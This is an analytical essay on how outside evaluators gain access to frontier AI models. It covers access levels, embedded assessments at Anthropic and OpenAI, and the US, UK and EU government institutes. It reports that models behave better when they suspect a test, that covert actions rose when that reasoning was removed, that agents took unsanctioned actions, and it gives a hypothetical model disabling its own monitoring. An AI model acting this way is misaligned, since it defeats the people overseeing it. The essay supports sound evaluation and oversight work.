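A researcher with an ordinary account can test a released model and publish the results without showing the company a draft, but sees only the model's answers. An evaluator inside the company may see unreleased models, training records and incident logs, under a contract that limits what it can publish. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fell between the two. OpenAI supplied the raw chain of thought, updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's claims, and a version of the model without its usual refusals. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and agreed to let OpenAI approve its post.

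### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matches them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means.

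At AL1, evaluators have black-box access and minimal information. They send the model prompts and read its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. This is enough to find many dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, especially if the developer supplies a version that does not refuse requests. The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models. For an unreleased model, developers usually ask for a non-disclosure agreement and some form of review before publication.

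Rare behaviour is easy to miss at this level of access. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator that asks 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it.

AL2 combines grey-box access, a partial view of the model's internals, with substantial information such as the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards. Evaluators might see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. If the forbidden answer is a single word, they can read the one-in-1,000 chance directly. The paper suggests AL2 for releases with a significant jump in ability. But a skilled analyst can also use log-probabilities to work out parts of the model's design, so developers have reason to ask for temporary accounts, limits on which files evaluators can open, and logs of evaluators' activity.

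At AL3, evaluators have white-box access and comprehensive information. They can examine the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, and can train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. The paper proposes AL3 for very large advances and for cases where the release decision depends on the results. The developer risks most at this level, because a careless or malicious evaluator could leak the company's methods or help someone steal the weights. Other industries protect comparable secrets with on-site document rooms, escorts and background checks.

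Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues list precautions that restrict who sees a secret and what they can take away, but none that require the developer to approve the evaluator's conclusions. They do not attach a standard contract to each level of access.

### Models that recognise tests

Deeper access has become more important because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this undermines black-box evaluations. A deceptive model could behave well whenever it suspects a test and differently after release, so a reassuring result may show only that the model recognised the test.

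Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to test whether suspecting a test changes its behavior. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, adding such passages reduced the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator that could only send prompts would have measured 13.2% in the first comparison and could not have learned that removing the passages nearly doubled the rate.

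Reading a model's chain of thought does not reveal every case in which it recognises a test, since it may not write this down. Anthropic searched the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unwritten recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written recognition. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising tests, some forms of misbehaviour became more common.

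Developers ran or took part in all of these experiments, which supports Apollo's point that outsiders cannot do this work alone, though Apollo would itself benefit from deeper access. The results do not show that every model behaves much worse when it does not suspect it is being tested, but an evaluator cannot know in advance which models do.

Apollo's main demand is that outside evaluators have tools equivalent to those of a developer's own testers, such as the ability to read activations or suppress a model's recognition of tests, unless the developer can show that these tools are unnecessary or that alternatives work as well. Apollo expects that sensitive work could take place in isolated environments. Its argument also implies that access dependence will grow, because as models get better at recognising tests, evaluators can learn less through a public account and need more help from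 the developer.

### From the September pledges to the October negotiations

Even white-box access to a model doesn't show evaluators whether the company's monitors cover its AI agents or whether anyone acts on the alarms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. It counts METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first such assessment.

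Early assessments could come with strict terms. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, each sent one researcher. Both researchers worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators and said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day, and OpenAI added within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". Later that month, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would be its first embedded evaluator. But Reuters reported that the companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

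Two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. They said the companies feared that embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals. One of them said the proposed precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at another company while embedded. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

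The fear of leaks justifies escorting evaluators better than it justifies editorial control over their reports. An escort can stop an evaluator from copying a design document. Editorial control can keep that document from being published, but it can also block findings that contain no secrets.

Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It said its right to approve reports by new evaluators would apply while those evaluators learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company.

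OpenAI denied seeking approval of whole reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But under its earlier terms for METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and for the monitoring test, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI may have been describing the terms it planned to offer from then on.

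One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Reuters had not yet published its account, so the publicity could not have started the change, though reporters' questions might have contributed.

### METR's place at Anthropic

On 14 October METR proposed terms for assessments, including timely publication, openness about redactions and access limits, and private interviews with staff. The evaluators' open letter had also demanded such interviews. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. The six METR employees at the company have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

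Of the exclusions, architecture is the most likely to matter for safety, because a new design could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR has separated the embedded team from its other staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

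In exchange for these restrictions, METR has much stronger publication rights. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms give Anthropic less control than the general veto it held over METR's reviews in the spring, or its right to redact any non-public information from the report of 5 November.

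Most evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge.
- In the top tier, which only METR has reached, they also have employee-like access.

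SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Starting with a limited trial is reasonable, but this gives a new evaluator two reasons to please the company, since it needs approval for its current report and hopes to move to a higher tier.

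Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect; bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell was commenting from outside, but the three METR and Redwood researchers at OpenAI had trouble keeping up with the records of a single incident.

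### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI chose four assessors for what it called a first phase. Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training.

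The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Its information on the agreements comes from the announcements quoted by thezvi and the general terms that OpenAI gave NPR and Reuters.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | First phase | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | First phase |
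| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | One training run; a broader test of monitors still under discussion | OpenAI's alignment tests | Model internals and training runs |
| Access to staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague, except on excluded subjects | Employees OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest others | OpenAI's general offer of discussions where the work needs them | Researchers OpenAI has approved | OpenAI's general offer of discussions where the work needs them |
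| Redaction | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Right to publish | No company veto | Two reports, with a special rule for information from staff | Findings, after redaction | Findings, after redaction, but no results on internal-only models | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
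| Right to disclose a refusal | May say whether redactions were justified | May disclose refused confirmations and explain the effect of redactions | May disclose major redactions, under OpenAI's stated practice | May disclose major redactions, under OpenAI's stated practice | May disclose major redactions, under OpenAI's stated practice |

METR appears twice, with much wider scope at Anthropic. The difference cannot be due to METR's competence and probably reflects what each developer was willing to allow. Within its one training run, METR can still set its own priorities and repeatedly adjust its searches and experiments, using samples from checkpoints, training records and monitoring records.

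Goodfire's work comes closest to white-box evaluation, but its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thought it looked much like contract work for OpenAI. Developers may find it easier to give deep access to evaluators who report mainly to them. The public benefits if OpenAI fixes the faults that Goodfire finds, but may learn little about how serious they were.

### Apollo's attestation rule

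Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo may disclose this and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

In the earlier invented example, an engineer knows that a model once disabled its monitoring during ordinary work at the company. If she tells Apollo, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the incident. Apollo can report the incident if OpenAI confirms it or if Apollo finds the log. Otherwise, it must leave the incident out, but it can write that OpenAI refused an attestation and that the report's conclusion about internal use is therefore less certain.

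The rule has a legitimate purpose, because employees can misremember events or know only some of the facts. A formal confirmation is also stronger evidence than an informal remark, and OpenAI could not easily disown it later.

However, Apollo can independently search only the records it is allowed to see. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and evaluation periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. If the log falls outside the agreed period, Apollo may be unable to prove what the engineer said.

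Asking for an attestation also reveals to OpenAI that someone has talked. If only two people knew about the incident, the company could easily guess which of them had talked. After the dismissals of Korbak and Balesni, an engineer might decide to say nothing.

Readers may also find a refusal hard to interpret. Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to 100 accounts from employees, 70 of which are true, and OpenAI confirms half of the true ones and none of the false ones. Its 65 refusals would then cover 35 true accounts and 30 false ones. A reader who knows only that OpenAI refused could not tell a false rumour from a real incident. Apollo's report would be more informative if OpenAI had to say whether it refused because the account was wrong or because it was confidential.

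Even so, the right to disclose refusals is valuable. Without it, Apollo might know of an allegation it could not mention and still have to publish a report that looked complete.

### How far the OpenAI terms fall short

Altman promised employee-like access in September, but the November agreements do not provide it. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors really seemed able to talk to employees. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

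An employee who notices something odd can look in a neighbouring project or ask a colleague. An assessor hired for a specific job may have to ask OpenAI to widen the scope first, which reveals to the company what the assessor suspects.

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI often approves the individual members of assessment teams and can set different terms for each organisation. More seriously, thezvi noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had presented such checks as a central purpose of embedded evaluators. If Leicht is right about the market, these checks are also where evaluators would be most tempted to soften their findings.

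OpenAI defends itself by saying that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. thezvi welcomed the choice of credible partners and useful investigations, and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run them.

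METR's history at Anthropic supports the argument for starting small. Anthropic held a veto over METR's reviews in March and had given it up for the embedded team by October. A narrow scope can also make an assessment more rigorous. Apollo's four claims are specific enough to test, while a small team with access to everything might try to examine too much to test any claim well.

But a first phase also gives evaluators an incentive to soften their reports. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and information about how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI and METR have only a preliminary agreement on the broader test of monitors. If these plans remain unsettled when the evaluators write their first reports, OpenAI can still withdraw a valuable opportunity from each of them. OpenAI could reduce this pressure by committing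 to the next assessment before it sees the first report.

### Contract terms and the threats they address

Charnock, Williams and colleagues set out safeguards for both sides of an embedded assessment. Most of them address a specific threat:

| Threat | Terms that address it |
|---|---|
| An evaluator takes trade secrets to a rival | Supervision, separation from unrelated work, limits on what leaves the site, vetting of staff, and a waiting period before they work elsewhere |
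| A report creates legal or reputational problems for the developer | Agreed procedures for publishing, redacting sensitive information and responding to legal demands for it |
| The assessment takes up too much staff time | Standard contracts and a designated company contact |
| The developer refuses relevant information | Access equal to that of comparable employees, with specific reasons for any refusal |
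| The developer removes an unfavourable finding | A narrow right of redaction, editorial control for the evaluator, and a statement of whether redactions affect the conclusions |
| The developer ignores a serious finding | Review by a named senior employee, escalation to the board, and a public response to the recommendations |

They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. If an evaluator publishes every three months, outsiders will notice a late or missing report, whereas they may never learn of a one-off assessment that the developer kept quiet. The authors also want evaluators, as embedded assessments mature, to be able to take serious concerns to a government body if other mechanisms have not resolved them.

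The waiting period in the first row could increase access dependence. If a contract bars an entire organisation from working elsewhere, the evaluator loses the protection of having several developers to work with. METR's separation of its embedded team is a better solution because it restricts only the people who know the secrets, while the rest of the organisation can keep working with other developers.

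### Whether deeper access requires control over conclusions

METR's terms at Anthropic show that a developer can give an evaluator deep access without keeping a right to approve the evaluator's conclusions. The terms that matter most are that the developer has no veto, that both sides agree on a short list of redaction categories before the work begins, and that the evaluator may say when a redaction was unjustified. A deadline for comments would also prevent the developer from delaying a report indefinitely. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes some of this protection. OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it decides what counts as confidential.

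Under any contract, evaluators may still have to delay publishing details of weaknesses like those METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring system until the developer has fixed them, because attackers or AI agents could exploit the details. A fixed repair period, after which the evaluator may publish, would keep the delay from becoming permanent.

Evaluators' own systems can also be vulnerable. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. It believed they had not accessed any sensitive information. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for the information it holds, from public to restricted within the organisation. After incidents in outside evaluators' test environments, OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. These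 are good reasons to keep the most dangerous models and files on company premises, where evaluators can still study them.

When an evaluator's evidence is itself a trade secret, such as the training method that explains why a model has become harder to monitor, no contract can make it available to readers. A second evaluator could check the conclusion, but the developer would have to invite that evaluator too.

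## Government institutes and the companies of their own country

Governments can inspect a bank or an aircraft factory without the owner's consent, but most government AI institutes have no such power over developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, much as METR and Apollo Research do. If a developer refuses, the institute can ask a minister to complain but cannot order the company to hand over the model.

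A government institute also answers to a ministry, which may have the job of promoting the AI industry. This creates a second pressure that charities do not face. Fear of losing access encourages an institute to write mildly about any developer, domestic or foreign, whose next model it hopes to test. A mandate that favours domestic companies encourages it to write mildly about them and severely about their foreign rivals. A law that guaranteed access would reduce the fear of losing it, but not the pressure to favour domestic companies.

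The table shows how each pressure could affect a government report on a model with a serious fault.

| Institute and model | Fear of losing access | Duty to promote industry |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, unreleased American model | Milder | Milder |
| US centre, Chinese model with public weights | No effect | Harsher |
| UK AISI, unreleased American model | Milder | Milder, if the government wants the developer's investment |
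| EU AI Office, any model on the European market | Little effect, because the law provides access | Depends on the company and on trade politics |

Both pressures on the American centre favour American developers, so a gap between its reports on American and Chinese models is not enough to identify which pressure caused it. UK AISI is a useful comparison because it relies on the same American developers for access, but to UK AISI they are foreign companies.

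### From safety institute to industry's point of contact

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which took shape in early 2024 after an executive order by President Biden. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST (2024) described the institute's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced AI. NIST also expected the institute's tests and guidelines to speed up safe innovation, so the institute had some duty towards industry from the start.

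On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. The full title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In the statement, Lutnick said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," but he also promised that commercial AI would stay secure by national security standards.

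CAISI's name changed again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an order of 29 September that required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes the centre "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. It has six tasks:

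- help write guidelines and voluntary standards for security
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks
- assess American and "adversary" systems, the use of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other covert behaviour
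- coordinate with other agencies, among them the Defense Department and the intelligence services
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and help secure American dominance of international standards.

Two features of this list could affect what the centre reports. It mentions searching for backdoors and covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, although an American model could have the same faults. The centre may still find such faults in its general evaluations, but its mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with hacking, biology and chemical weapons as examples. The examples don't include loss of control over a company's own agents or weaknesses in a developer's internal monitoring.

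The sixth task is harder to reconcile with candid reporting. If the centre published a serious safety failure in an American model, foreign regulators could cite the report in support of rules the centre has to oppose. The mandate does not call for staff to change any finding, and accurate testing can help American companies by making their products more trustworthy. But an official deciding whether to publish would have a reason not to that is unrelated to access.

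### Agreements that leave publication unexplained

The centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part in the testing, some of which can happen in classified settings.

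NIST says the results help developers make voluntary improvements to their products and give the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and international competition. In the announcement, it mentions no duty to publish and does not explain whether a developer may redact or approve a public report. METR at least discloses in its notes on independence what OpenAI or Anthropic could remove. When the American centre publishes nothing about a model, the reason could be official secrecy, a contract or the centre's own caution.

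By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some on unreleased models. There appear to be only two public reports devoted to individual American models, both from 2024, which is under 5% of the total. Some of the other evaluations may have been small, and developers may have described them in system cards. Even so, the government itself has published very little about this work.

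A second voluntary process followed in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on models with advanced hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross a classified threshold. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to selected "trusted partners". Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. In August, Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised the framework.

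The federation objects that the same director helps set the standard and then applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Officials have less reason to soften a classified finding, because it cannot embarrass the developer in the press. But the public learns nothing from it, and officials who later decide to publish a summary face all the usual pressures to soften it.

The American government also has bargaining power that METR lacks. According to NIST, the centre has agreed to support AI evaluation for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies. A developer that wants to sell to those agencies has a reason to stay on good terms with the centre. The government may also be willing to take stronger action. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions that in June 2026 the government allowed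 only citizens to use two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. If so, a developer that shut out the centre would be taking a real risk. But other officials hold the power to restrict a product, and the centre cannot count on them to use it in defence of a critical report.

### Late 2026: closer to the White House, and silent

The centre's independence from the White House weakened during 2026. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce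 Department. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

By then the centre had also stopped publishing research, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. The administration had hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The centre's annual budget was $10 million, far less than its British counterpart's. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to favour the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre's status.

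None of these accounts describes a finding that anyone changed. An organisation that loses two directors in a few months might stop publishing without any political instruction, and this one has stopped publishing on Chinese models as well as American ones. The closer supervision does, however, strengthen the second pressure. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on safety controls, which he described as "self-policing". A severe government report on one of the signatories would have made that approach look inadequate.

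Some of the centre's joint work did reach the public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale AI developed it with the centre and tested about 30 frontier models. The models usually answered even when they had identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit. The result is unflattering for the industry as a whole, but it was announced by Scale AI rather than the government.

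### Five reports on Chinese models and two on American ones

The centre's reports on individual models or model families show how its choice of subject has changed:

| Model | Published | Delay after release | Form | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with UK AISI) | November 2024 | About four weeks | Technical report | Strengths and weaknesses, without a verdict on safety |
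| OpenAI's o1 (with UK AISI) | December 2024 | About two weeks | Technical report | The same |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | About six weeks for V3.1, the newest | Long report | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Short web report | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading American ones |
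| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Tested in April | Web report with appendix | About eight months behind, but cheap for its ability |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days | 21 pages | Probably the best model with public weights; mixed safeguards |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Web report | Well behind the leaders at hacking; safeguards allow misuse |

Both reports on American models came out before the mandate changed in June 2025, and all five on Chinese models came out after. The two groups differ much less in delay than in number of reports. The reports on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out at least as quickly as most of those on Chinese models, although the Kimi K3 report was the fastest.

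The language was harshest in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* opened with Lutnick's claims that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the term "adversary AI". The evaluation behind this language did find large security gaps. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (phrasing designed to get past a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American reference models. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

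The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had described a similar weakness more gently. The American institute found that public jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most cases, and added that this matched earlier research on other AI systems. That context was accurate and probably helped readers in 2024, but it also made the result sound ordinary. The DeepSeek release, by contrast, put the equivalent result under a heading about shortcomings and risks. The two reports came out under different administrations and used different tests, so the contrast does not prove that anyone softened the first or exaggerated the second.

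Later reports on Chinese models were calmer, and some of their findings favoured the Chinese developers. In 2025 NIST stressed that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the Chinese model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with differences across the seven ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In the same report, the centre rejected DeepSeek's claim that the model was level with American models about two months old, and put it about eight months behind. The centre noted that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance.

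CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was similarly even-handed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, though it resisted a more persistent automated search for attacks less well than American models did. It refused most openly malicious hacking questions but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks. A centre determined to disparage Chinese products could have left out the favourable results. CAISI's reports from December 2025 onwards also carry no statement by the Commerce Secretary, which suggests that the strongest language in 2025 came from politicians and not from the people who ran the tests.

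The choice of tests still reflects the mandate. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* measures how often models agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. A buyer might well want to know this, and the centre also ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-5. But it has published no equivalent test for the American government's preferred claims, so its results can't show whether a model favours those.

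### Innocent explanations, and how far they reach

The simplest innocent explanation is that testing a model with public weights requires no permission. The centre downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai had no contract that let it review the report and no future access to withdraw. This explains why the centre is free to publish on Chinese models, but it explains less well why there are no reports on released American models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the centre measured the safeguards of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the general public uses them. It also tested Kimi K3 before the planned release of the weights. It could presumably write a separate report on an American model's public safeguards without special access.

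For its capability tests, however, the centre needed the companies' cooperation to get versions of the American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with some safeguards switched off. Even its comparison of Chinese with American models therefore depends partly on American developers. If a harsh report on GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to withdraw such versions, the centre could not use them as a baseline in its next report on a Chinese model.

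Another good explanation is that institutes report faults to American developers confidentially so that the developers can repair them before anyone publishes them. Once the weights of a Chinese model are on thousands of computers, nobody can withdraw it, so a public warning may be the only useful response. For American models, this argument supports delaying publication until the fault is repaired, but not withholding it permanently.

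Chinese developers also disclose less about their own models, so a government test adds more to public knowledge. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of those specific models, only nine of which had results by launch. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, but several publish system cards with their main releases. Z.ai had reported no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2.

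Finally, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and a small staff with that instruction will naturally write about China first. This means the staff were not being timid, but it is also the plainest form of the second pressure, because the government chose which country's models would have their faults reported to the public.

The centre's published coverage is therefore selective, and its mandate is the best-documented cause. Fear of losing access may also have contributed. There is no public evidence that the centre understated a particular finding about an American model, because outsiders have almost no recent reports on American models to check.

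### The British institute and its American subjects

UK AISI faces different pressures. The leading developers it tests are foreign, except for Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. The British government also wants these companies to invest in Britain. Its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covered possible investment in data centres as well as closer cooperation with UK AISI, so the same company was both a prospective investor and a subject of testing. A severe report could in principle endanger the investment as well as UK AISI's access to the company's models.

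The institute set out its publication policy in a 2024 statement of its approach to evaluations. It said that it provided additional checks but was not a regulator, and that developers remained responsible for release decisions. It planned to publish selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It would also keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could prepare a model to pass the tests. These limits are sensible, but the policy lets the institute choose which results to publish.

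UK AISI's adverse findings of 2026 are evidence of candour. In August it reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task. These results don't advertise a product the way Leicht says alarming abilities can, because customers do not want an agent that attacks systems it should leave alone. If UK AISI had been trying hard to please developers, it could have published only the ability scores and reported the unrequested behaviour privately.

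But like METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, these findings are about the behavior of models rather than managers. They also do not show whether a developer asked for changes to the drafts.

UK AISI also helps to separate the two pressures, because it published critical findings about American models while the American centre's reports on individual models covered only Chinese ones. Fear of losing access cannot easily explain this difference by itself. The institutes' different mandates can explain it, but so could UK AISI's larger budget, its steadier leadership and the amount of classified work on the American side.

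The two institutes' joint report on Kimi K3 shows how presentation can protect companies without hiding a result. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model attempted a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The report states elsewhere that the two most capable released models with private weights finished the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, but it does not name them.

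The unnamed American models succeeded far more often than Kimi K3, so a reader worried about hacking might consider them more important. The institutes had reasons to emphasize Kimi K3. It was the subject of the report, naming the best tool could help criminals choose it, and the American models had some of their safeguards disabled for the test. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Even so, the headline findings present the American models' greater ability only as a standard that the Chinese model failed to reach.

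### What legal powers change in the European Union

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can require companies to give it access to their general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Office to evaluate a model when the company's documents are not enough to show whether the company is obeying the law, or when the Office needs to investigate a serious risk. This access can be through a software interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Office can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The Act does not require a government test of every model.

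A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. In the earlier model of an evaluator's choice, candour raised the risk of losing access by 15 percentage points. Softening a report therefore saved 6 units of access, twice the expected loss of 3 units from exposure. If a legal right to access cut the added risk to 2 points, softening would save 0.8 units, and candour would be the better choice.

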